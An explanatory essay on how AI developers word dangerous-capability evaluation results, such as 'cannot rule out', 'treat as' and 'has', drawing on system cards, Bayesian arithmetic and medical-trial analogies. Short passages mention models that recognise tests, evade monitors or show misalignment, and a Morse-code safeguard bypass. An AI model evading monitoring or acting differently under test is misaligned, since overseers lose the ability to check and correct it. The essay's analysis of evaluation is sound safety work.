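# Confusing "cannot rule out" with "has the capability" in reports of AI risk

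## What a rule-out test is and what failing one shows

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They ask, for instance, whether the model could help someone with basic science training make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the company's testing, still described even its most advanced models as too weak to pose severe risks of this kind. Newer models do well on many of the tests that used to show such weakness, so developers write that they "cannot rule out" the dangerous ability. News reports, officials and some risk models then treat the ability, or even the harm, as established, though the tests established neither.

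When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, which includes the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how these evaluations work at Google DeepMind. Staff pick a set of tasks that stand for the abilities a criminal would need, try to get the model to score highly on them, and compare the result with a score they have tied in advance to a capability threshold. This threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. According to the paper, the usual purpose is to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, so no extra protection is necessary.

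Thresholds describe what a person could do with the model. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources available. A model that only repeats what a library book explains just as well provides close to zero uplift, even if its text looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift in studies where some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without.

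### Why developers use easy tests

Nobody can test the real ability directly, because that would mean giving novices a model and a laboratory and seeing whether they made a weapon. Harmless substitutes for this test exist, but they are slow. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, said when it revised its safety policy in February that it had supported an extensive trial in a working biology laboratory. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models have been released by the time the studies finish.

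So developers rely on proxies, such as questions about virology, troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, and short computational biology tasks. OpenAI runs inexpensive automated tests on every model its framework covers. When it wants more evidence, it does "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and probing by outside experts.

A proxy test is good for ruling out a capability when it is easier than the real task and tests something the real task requires. If a model can't answer exam questions about growing a virus, it is very unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through the whole job. But a model that can answer them may still lack other abilities the job requires. Nobody is sure how much of the difficulty lies in those other abilities, either. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it remains uncertain how much hands-on laboratory skill matters relative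 to theoretical knowledge.

The same card has a clearer example from outside biology. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 beat most of the scores Anthropic had set for short research tasks. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its staff, and none believed the model could do the whole job with the tools available now or soon, though some thought it might come close with much better software around it. A survey of 16 colleagues is weak evidence, but doing short research tasks is clearly different from doing the whole job.

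The vocabulary is confusing because passing a test is usually good news, but a model that passes these tasks *fails* to be ruled out. The test gives a firm answer only when the model does badly. Anthropic calls such tests rule-out evaluations, and most of its dangerous-capability tests are of this kind. It states that a score above the line does not automatically amount to a "rule-in", a positive finding that the model has the capability. Such a score means the test can no longer help rule the capability out. Anthropic has separate rule-in evaluations with higher bars, but even those do not settle the matter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence and make the determination, the official decision on whether to treat the model as past the threshold.

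A failed rule-out is a result that no longer shows the model to be too weak. This is easy to get backwards. Anthropic reports that people working with Opus 4.6 in one virology trial "failed to reach the rule-out threshold". This means they scored low enough that the trial remained evidence against the capability, even though "failed" sounds like bad news.

### Four claims that sound alike

When an airport metal detector beeps, it has not cleared the passenger, but the passenger may not have a weapon, since a belt buckle can also set it off. If there is a weapon, a hand search may find it before it gets on the plane. And if a knife does get on the plane, the passenger may have forgotten it was in his coat. Each of these steps has a counterpart in AI testing.

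| | At the airport | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detector has not cleared the passenger | The tests do not show that the model is below the threshold |
| 2 | The passenger has a weapon | The model is above the threshold |
| 3 | The weapon will get past the other checks | The released product, with its safeguards, gives that help |
| 4 | Someone will get hurt | Serious harm is likely |

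None of these claims implies the one below it. Moving down a row always takes a new fact.

Saying that a capability cannot be ruled out does not settle whether the model has it, and two developers that made much the same claim later reached opposite answers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company, which was still testing a coming model called Astra, could not rule out that it had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. When it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) stated that it does reach the Critical level. Opus 4.6 scored too high on automated biology tests for Anthropic to rule out abilities that may be prerequisites for its upper weapons threshold, which concerns substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic then considered trials with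 human participants and the judgment of outside experts, and determined that the model falls short of the threshold.

Safeguards can make a product less helpful to a malicious user than its underlying model could be. Developers often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to measure what the model could do unrestrained, but most customers never use that version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A finding about the model's ability is therefore true of both, but a finding about how much help a stranger can get from it may be true of only one. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for measuring ability and safeguards separately, argues that test scores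 for knowledge alone overstate risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them. It also argues that refusal rates alone understate risk, since a model that refuses most requests may give usable answers to the few it accepts.

Harm also requires, among other things, a person who wants to cause it and has the materials and patience to try. A test of the model provides no information about such people.

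### Two opposite mistakes

Readers misread "cannot rule out" in two ways. Some take it to mean that the model has the capability, or that disaster is likely. Others conclude that there is no risk because the developer demonstrated nothing dangerous. An airport guard would make similar mistakes by arresting everyone who sets off the metal detector, or by letting them all through because he hasn't seen a gun.

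Both guards are making an argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of proof that something is false as proof that it is true, or the lack of proof that it is true as proof that it is false. Anthropic avoided both forms when it announced the revised policy. It said that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but that these results alone are not a strong argument that the risk is high.

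A failure to find something *can* be good evidence that it is absent, provided that somebody looked properly. If the detector reliably picks up guns and stays silent, the guard has a good reason to think there is no gun. A successful rule-out works in the same way. What has to be asked each time is how the test would have come out if the capability were there, and how it would have come out if it were not. (That comparison also decides how far a failed rule-out should raise the probability of the capability, which is rarely by nothing and rarely to certainty.)

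### Saturated, conflicting and missing tests

"We cannot rule it out" can describe quite different situations, and the words alone do not reveal which one a developer is in.

Sometimes a test is saturated, meaning that new models all score near the top and it can no longer distinguish between them. Most of the automated biology tests for Anthropic's upper threshold were saturated by the time of Opus 4.6, and the company left some tests that the previous model had already saturated out of the system card. A high score on a saturated test is weak evidence about the new model in particular.

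In other cases the tests are informative but disagree. In a trial of creative biology, people with access to Opus 4.6 performed about twice as well as people without it, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. The disagreement was sharper by November, in Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, and 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought the task impossible within 16 hours without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Repeating the trial would not settle whether saving a lot of time on a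 plan that probably won't work counts as dangerous help. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what sort of number would have changed the decision.

Sometimes the developer has not run the test that would settle the question. OpenAI based its August announcement about Astra partly on strong early results, but it had done only a few days of preliminary evaluations and had more to come. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of its own, because it prioritizes biology and relies on partners for the rest. When no test has been run, "cannot rule out" means only that the developer has not checked, and it would be equally true of a weak model that nobody had examined.

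### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Even a successful rule-out is less secure than it looks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the standard argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out, and they have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything the model can do. Further training, better prompts or better tools might turn the failure into a success.

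Their main example was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, it first exploited only 5% of cases of a common memory flaw in software. A project named Naptime then gave the unchanged model better tools and procedures, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. This fits a distinction from philosophy that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI, between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). On that account, a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", but testers can observe only its performance.

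OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of the testing is to get an *upper* bound. The objection is fair, because ruling out a capability means asserting that the model's ability lies below some line, and a lower bound cannot establish that.

Rule-out tests are still partly workable for misuse by people, because testers don't have to find everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, testers only need to get more out of the model than the people who would misuse it. Testers have real advantages here, such as helpful-only models and the option of training a model specifically for the dangerous task. They can reasonably expect to outdo amateurs, but are much less likely to outdo a state with money and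 specialists, and Shah and colleagues add that an attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. A sensible developer therefore wants a wide margin. A model that scores near zero on easy questions after serious effort by testers is probably too weak to do the dangerous task, while one that scores just under the threshold could cross it with better tools.

A failed rule-out still does not show that the model has the capability, because the lower bound applies only to the tested task. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of similar ones, but carrying out a real attack is a different task. Poor testing makes a model look weaker than it is, while an easy proxy task can make it look closer to the real ability than it is, and these opposite errors may not cancel out.

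*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cited a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release.

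Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves at random with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 5%, testers need roughly 3/*p* trials, or about three million for a behaviour that occurs once in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues more generally that when the true rate of harm is low enough, no realistic number of clean results can certify that the harm is absent, and that developers should look for another kind of evidence. Combining several sources of evidence may not help much if the model can recognise tests and uses the same strategy in all of them, because that strategy then affects every result.

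## How system cards word an unresolved result

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave the model stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, under a set of requirements called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include filters against extended help with weapons and defences against theft of the model. Anthropic reported in the system card that it could not rule out the kind of uplift that ASL-3 is meant to guard against. It was more explicit in its announcement, where it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if they did not.

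Both statements mean only that the tests did not show the model to be below the threshold. That was enough for Anthropic to apply the stronger protections, because its policy at the time required them both when a model had reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. An outsider who knows only that ASL-3 is switched on can't tell which case applies. At the same launch, Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection up for Opus 4.

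OpenAI faced the same problem in July with a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code by itself. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It added in the next sentence that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used the same formula for GPT-5 in August. It explained that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level, and that a series of gains that each look minor could together bring a model to that level.

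This is unusually candid, but because of the word "definitive", a company could write the same sentence whether its suspicion was strong or faint. OpenAI's evidence was mixed. The outside experts it consulted thought the agent could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. But they also thought that beginners would still need practical skills, and that errors in the agent's answers could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

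### What "treat as" means

"Treat as" has since become the usual phrase at both companies. It describes precautionary treatment, which means applying a threshold's safeguards to a model without concluding that the model has crossed the threshold. Similarly, a bouncer who turns away a man without identification treats him as under 21 without concluding that he is.

A reader who sees "we treat the model as having the capability" can usually infer that the developer had not convincingly ruled the capability out. The inference is not certain, because Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. Strictly speaking, the phrase is not a claim about the model. Shortening it by a few words turns it into "the model has the capability", which is a different statement and needs different evidence.

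### Anthropic's move away from yes or no

Anthropic's older policy required, roughly, that the company add the next set of protections once it could no longer show that a model was well below a threshold. The version it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk, as Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new rules. Besides system cards, Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models and explain how their abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the last risk report.

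An argument about overall risk can include degrees of confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) into numbered claims of different strength. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and mitigation of the catastrophic harm such misalignment might cause "somewhat likely". Readers can see that the second claim is the weaker support, which a single yes or no would hide.

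A drawback of the change is that the company best placed to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold has less reason to do so. The thresholds are still in the policy, but Anthropic states in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This makes sense for the company, because the answer is expensive to get and would not change what it does. But other people also want the answer. A government planning its defences against a biological attack, for example, would like to know whether beginners can now get serious help from a model.

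Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and deploy them. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could do the work without one. Anthropic had revised its threshold for new weapons by August 2026, so its statements earlier that year about Opus 4.6 and the upper weapons threshold do not directly apply to CB-2.

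### The Claude Mythos 5.1 card

In the Mythos 5.1 card, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic worded one finding about CB-1 in several ways. The summary reads "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It adds that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities. After reviewing the automated biology tests, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

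Only the sentence in the summary puts the model above the threshold. A charitable reader can partly reconcile it with the others, since a judgment need not be fully confident, and Anthropic adds in the summary that it holds its judgment with some uncertainty. That remark covers CB-1 and CB-2 together, so it's unclear how much of the uncertainty belongs to each. But people who think something is probably true don't usually write that it "may" be true and that they are treating it as true to be conservative.

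The summary also defines CB-1 more loosely, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon". The full definition requires *significant* help, covers deployment as well as production, and applies only to weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Making a small amount of a known agent is much easier than using it to kill thousands of people. Anthropic may well be confident that the model helps with synthesis but unsure whether it helps enough with everything else. If so, the summary uses the term CB-1 for a lesser ability than the one in the full definition.

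The reasoning in the body supports only the cautious wording. Anthropic had treated the earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities without knowing whether they did. If they did, a more capable model almost certainly has them too, so Anthropic should treat the new model the same way. But it still doesn't know whether any of these models has the capabilities.

Other cards from the same months suggest that "we judge" was loose drafting rather than a new finding. In June, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the summary for Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same words for Claude Opus 5 in July. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, it went back to "treat" in the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, even though that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests. This change would be strange if Anthropic had just concluded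 that its best model has the capability.

The Mythos 5 card first gave the risk from misalignment as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Changing one verb would correct the CB-1 sentence in the same way.

Even the usual formula has a smaller flaw, which is that it uses one verb for both a precaution and a finding. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2 capabilities". The company has left the CB-1 question open, but it determined that Mythos 5.1, at least, does not cross the CB-2 threshold, because of weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment and a tendency to settle on the same design however people prompt it. Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5.1's help with advanced biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models such as Opus 5. A reader who inferred the model's abilities from its safeguards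 would therefore wrongly place it above CB-2.

The best wording in the card is about a test of a different ability, planning and running a covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appears to be saturated and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Readers can see that the score was high and why it doesn't settle anything.

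Some of the biology tests have similar weaknesses. In one, models design DNA fragments to get past screening by gene-synthesis companies, and Anthropic doubts that the test is a good guide to whether the designs would work. Anthropic has more evidence in biology, including ratings from experts who worked with the model, so it needn't use the same label there. Still, "inconclusive" is much closer than "has" to what the body of the card supports on CB-1.

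### One verb for two findings at OpenAI

OpenAI has also changed its wording. The biology assessment in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days after the Mythos 5.1 card, no longer includes the line about lacking "definitive evidence". OpenAI still acknowledges the uncertainty, concluding that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adding that laboratory studies of uplift may yet change this conclusion. In one respect this improves on the 2025 wording, because it identifies the kind of evidence that could settle the matter.

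But at the start of the same chapter, OpenAI says it has determined that Astra "reaches" the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. The evidence for these two findings is very different.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the cybersecurity threshold. By 1 September, it had tested the model further and said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model meets the threshold. In the meantime, Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, using two flaws that nobody had known about.

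Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding such flaws and building working attacks on them in *many* well-protected critical systems without human help. Two systems are not many, so OpenAI still had to use some judgment, but its testers had seen the model do a large part of what the threshold describes.

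In the biology tests for the High level, the model answered questions about laboratory work. Three of the four scores were above the marks OpenAI set, but two of those tests may be saturated, and one of the scores cleared its mark only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. "Reaches" is fair for the hacking result, but the card's evidence on biology supports only "treated as".

| Date | Model and ability | Wording | What the wording means |
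|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, weapons | "not yet determined" | The tests do not show that the model is below the threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | "treat" as High, without "definitive evidence" | The safeguards apply; the capability is an open question |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, CB-1 | "treat the model as having" | The safeguards apply |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, hacking | "cannot rule out" | The tests do not show that the model is below the threshold |
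| 1 September 2026 | Astra, hacking | "meets" | The model is above the threshold |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-1 (summary) | "has" | The model is above the threshold |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-1 (body) | "may cross" | The tests do not show that the model is below the threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, biology (overview) | "reaches" | The model is above the threshold |
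| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, biology (detailed assessment) | "precautionarily treated as High" | The safeguards apply; the capability is an open question |

None of these phrases describes how much the released product can help a stranger, or how likely anyone is to be harmed. The Mythos 5.1 card has the strongest wording on capability, but its separate statement about harm is fairly reassuring. Anthropic writes there that its protections make the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible".

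The level of risk that a tester cannot rule out also matters. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested models from many developers for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and sorted them into three zones. Green-zone models are fit for routine release, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or release of red-zone models. On biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not definitively rule out the yellow zone for most of the models, and it wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to say more. It found no model past a red line in any of the areas it tested.

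The possibility left open here is an early-warning level, well short of the red line. Someone who repeats "cannot rule out" but omits "yellow" makes an early warning sound like an emergency. Like "treat as", the zones also combine a finding with a response, since yellow is both an estimate of the risk and an instruction about safeguards. A model may be rated yellow because its results worried the testers or only because they could not clear it.

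### Stating the guess and the confidence separately

In the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic raises its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. This is reasonable, just as a family that learns its smoke alarm is faulty has more reason to worry about fire, even if nothing is burning. But the rating alone doesn't show whether Anthropic found more danger or became less confident in its assessment methods, so the company deserves credit for giving the reason.

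METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separated its estimate of the risk from its judgment of the evidence when it examined Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July. METR also wrote that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and that it was not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A journalist could still quote only one of these judgments.

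METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to keep the models aligned. Its guess will therefore become less reliable as models improve, even if nobody discovers anything new about the models' aims. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

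No developer quoted above gives a best guess of this kind about known biological weapons, unless Anthropic meant "we judge" as one. If it did, it could have made the summary one line longer and written that it thinks the model probably gives beginners significant help, that its tests cannot establish this, and that it is applying the safeguards either way.

According to the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra has capabilities that *could* enable it to evade monitoring. The institute said that it had not directly tested whether Astra does evade monitors, and that it was making no claim about how well monitoring works overall. Six days after the card was published, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

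### How developers get from results to conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain how their test results supported their conclusions. A company might report that its model matched or beat human experts on biology questions, then conclude that the model was not too dangerous without explaining why. OpenAI placed its o3 model "on the cusp" of the High level but did not say what results would have shown that the model had reached it.

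Later cards partly address this. For each biology test in the Astra card, OpenAI gives an indicative mark and explains its source. For the troubleshooting tests, the mark is often the score of an 80th-percentile expert. For three new tests of biological prediction, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting such marks is difficult. Anthropic also sets marks for what it calls notable performance on its automated tests.

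Even with a mark for each test, a developer still has to decide how many marks a model must beat and how to weigh the results against experts' impressions. Anthropic writes that its automated tests are necessary but not sufficient for deciding about models of this class, and it also relies on reports from people who worked with the model. Mowshowitz, writing about the Mythos 5.2 card in November, described the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He thinks the decisions are mostly good, but he worries that abilities are creeping up with each release, and he is not convinced that this method will catch the model that makes a real jump.

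Anthropic published far more support for its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" than for its conclusion that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", though the second sounds like the bigger discovery. On CB-2, it lists four weaknesses and describes what reviewers saw, including scaling errors by a factor of ten or more, dose figures that proved to be guesses, and accurate citations attached to the wrong conclusions. On CB-1, it offers some test scores and the comparison with earlier models, but doesn't describe what a beginner could now accomplish with the model's help. The imbalance comes from a sensible precautionary policy, under which a company needs a good argument to leave safeguards off but hardly any argument to put them on.

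## How much a failed rule-out raises the probability of the capability

A failed rule-out is evidence that a model has the capability, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often models *without* the capability get the same result. A score above the rule-out threshold is grounds for suspicion if such models almost never score that high, but it shows very little if nearly all of them do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

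In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have some dangerous capability. All 100 score too high for testers to rule it out, but so do half of the other 900. Testers therefore can't rule out the capability in 550 models, and only 100 of those have it. The probability that any one of the 550 has the capability is 100 in 550, or about 18%, up from 10% before the test. The failed rule-out is some evidence of the capability, but the model is still much more likely to lack it.

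To put this in general form, let *p* be the prior, the probability that the model has the capability before anyone sees the test result. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the probability that a model without the capability still fails to be ruled out. If testers never manage to rule out a model that has the capability, the probability after a failed rule-out (the posterior) is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

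The numerator is the share of models that have the capability. The denominator adds the false alarms, so it is the share of all models that testers cannot rule out. The inputs in this table are illustrative, and none comes from a developer.

| Prior | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.9 | *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 53% | 50% |

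If the prior probability is 10%, a report that "we cannot rule it out" can leave it at 10% or raise it to 53%. A nearly worthless test can also lead to 53% if the prior was already 50%. Someone who hears only that the chance is about even can't tell whether the test found anything.

Under the same assumption, a failed rule-out is 1/*f* times as probable if the capability is present as if it is absent. This factor is called the likelihood ratio, and a failed rule-out can never multiply the probability of the capability by more than 1/*f*. If half of all weak models beat the test, the result can at most double the probability. Raising it from 10% to 90% would require an *f* of about 1.2%, or one false alarm for about every 80 weak models.

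Testers don't always get a capable model to score above the threshold. In 2025, SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, was examining ChatGPT agent when the product apparently changed, according to OpenAI. It stopped working through long chains of searches and reasoning and began to answer after one short step, and on part of the test it scored below the older o3. If testers get a capable model above the threshold only 80% of the time and *f* is 0.5, a failed rule-out raises a 10% prior to 15% rather than 18%, and a successful rule-out leaves a probability of about 4% instead of zero.

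### Why saturated tests are weak evidence

False alarms come from models that can score above the test's threshold but can't do the dangerous task. When AI models found the questions hard, few such models existed. General progress produces more of them, so the false-alarm rate *f* rises even though the test hasn't changed. Once every new model scores above the threshold, with or without the capability, *f* is 1 and the result doesn't change the probability that a model has the capability.

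In OpenAI's 2025 testing of ChatGPT agent, every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. These models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier without treating it as High in biology. If OpenAI was right about GPT-4o, a model can beat the average human score on this test without having the capability.

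Developers could estimate *f* by running the test on several old models that everyone agrees are too weak and counting how many beat the mark. The estimate would usually be too low, because the difficult cases are new models just short of the threshold, and these will beat an easy mark more often than an old model like GPT-4o does.

Leaked answers also raise *f*, because if a model finds the answers to a test online, its score overstates its ability. OpenAI originally reported that a version of o3 with web access scored 43% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but lowered the figure after a further effort to remove such cases. Contamination had been enough to raise o3's score above the median expert's 42%.

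A saturated test is still not reassuring, because the progress that pushes *f* towards 1 also makes it more likely that the newest model has the capability. But that worry is based on the trend, and would be just as strong if nobody had run the test.

### Several tests with the same weakness

Developers usually report several tests, and how much several failed rule-outs together raise the probability depends on how independent the tests are. Suppose a model beats the marks on three tests, each with *f* = 0.5. If the tests are independent, a model without the capability beats all three only one time in eight, and a prior of 10% rises to 47%. If the three tests always agree, the second and third add no information, and the probability is 18%, the same as after one test.

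Here, "independent" means that, among models that lack the capability, beating one mark does not make a model more likely to beat the next. Real tests are rarely independent in this sense. If a weak model that has beaten one mark has an 80% chance of beating each further mark, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the probability of the capability is 26%.

Many biology tests consist of written questions about written procedures, so a model that had read every virology paper but couldn't help a beginner with lab work would do well on all of them. Ten such tests therefore provide much less than ten times the evidence of one, and a developer would learn more from a single study that measured something else.

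### Where a prior could come from

The prior has to come from evidence other than the test. The natural place to start is the previous model. If well-informed people put its chance of having the capability at 20%, and the new model is a little better in general, then 20% or slightly more is sensible. Forecasts by experts and broad measures of ability help too. (If the old estimate already relied on the same test, a similar score from the new model shouldn't count again in full.)

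Past failed rule-outs would be the best guide to this probability, but developers have rarely determined whether the model had the capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra was above its threshold, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below one. In most other cases, the developer switched on the safeguards and left the question open.

People who assess models rely heavily on evidence from outside the system card. One AI safety researcher broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.5, but would have been much less sure with only the card to go on. Much of the researcher's confidence came from a prior based on the model being a modest improvement on its predecessors, METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, and assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests.

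Some disagreement about *p* is over what words mean. CB-1 requires that a model "significantly" help people who have basic training, and two experts who agree on what the model can do may still disagree about whether its help is significant.

Developers publish neither *p* nor *f*. Suppose one reader sets *p* at 5% and another at 40%, and both guess that *f* is 0.5. After reading the same card, they arrive at about 10% and 57%. Both calculations are correct, and neither reader can use the card to show that the other is wrong.

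### The parallel with medical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from a disease from 20% to 15%, and researchers give it to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. In a trial this small, the difference will fail to reach the usual standard of statistical significance about 85% of the time, and a researcher who then announced that the drug doesn't work would be mistaken. The statisticians' saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is right for a trial of 200 people. If researchers found no difference in a trial of 20,000, that would be good evidence that any effect was small.

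Researchers who want to show that two treatments work equally well use an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say three percentage points. Then they calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference, usually a 90% confidence interval, and conclude that the treatments are equivalent only if the whole range lies between −3 and +3.

Now suppose that 20 patients out of 100 die in each group. The observed difference is zero, but with so few patients the interval runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points, so the researchers have not shown equivalence. That failure does not prove that the treatments differ, since the results were identical.

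A rule-out test works like a one-sided equivalence test. The developer tries to show that the model's uplift is below some margin. Say the margin is a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of beginners who complete a task, and a study gives a best estimate of 10 points with an interval from −5 to 25. The developer can't rule out dangerous uplift, even though its best estimate is only half the margin. A larger study of the same model might give the same estimate with an interval from 6 to 14, and the developer could then rule out dangerous uplift. To show that the model *has* the capability, the developer would need an interval entirely above 20.

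Statisticians would call 1 − *f* the power of the rule-out test, meaning the chance that it clears a model without the capability. Small and noisy studies have little power, so their *f* is high. A developer with a very poor study can therefore honestly write "we cannot rule it out" about almost any model.

### ChatGPT agent's mixed results

OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with people on three sets of biology questions. One set was about virology, one was about faulty procedures, and one was about practical knowledge that people normally pick up only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience provided the human scores for the faulty-procedure questions.

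| Questions | Human score | ChatGPT agent | All the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above | Above |
| Faulty procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below | Below |
| Faulty procedures | 54% (expert consensus) | Below | Below |
| Practical knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above | Above |
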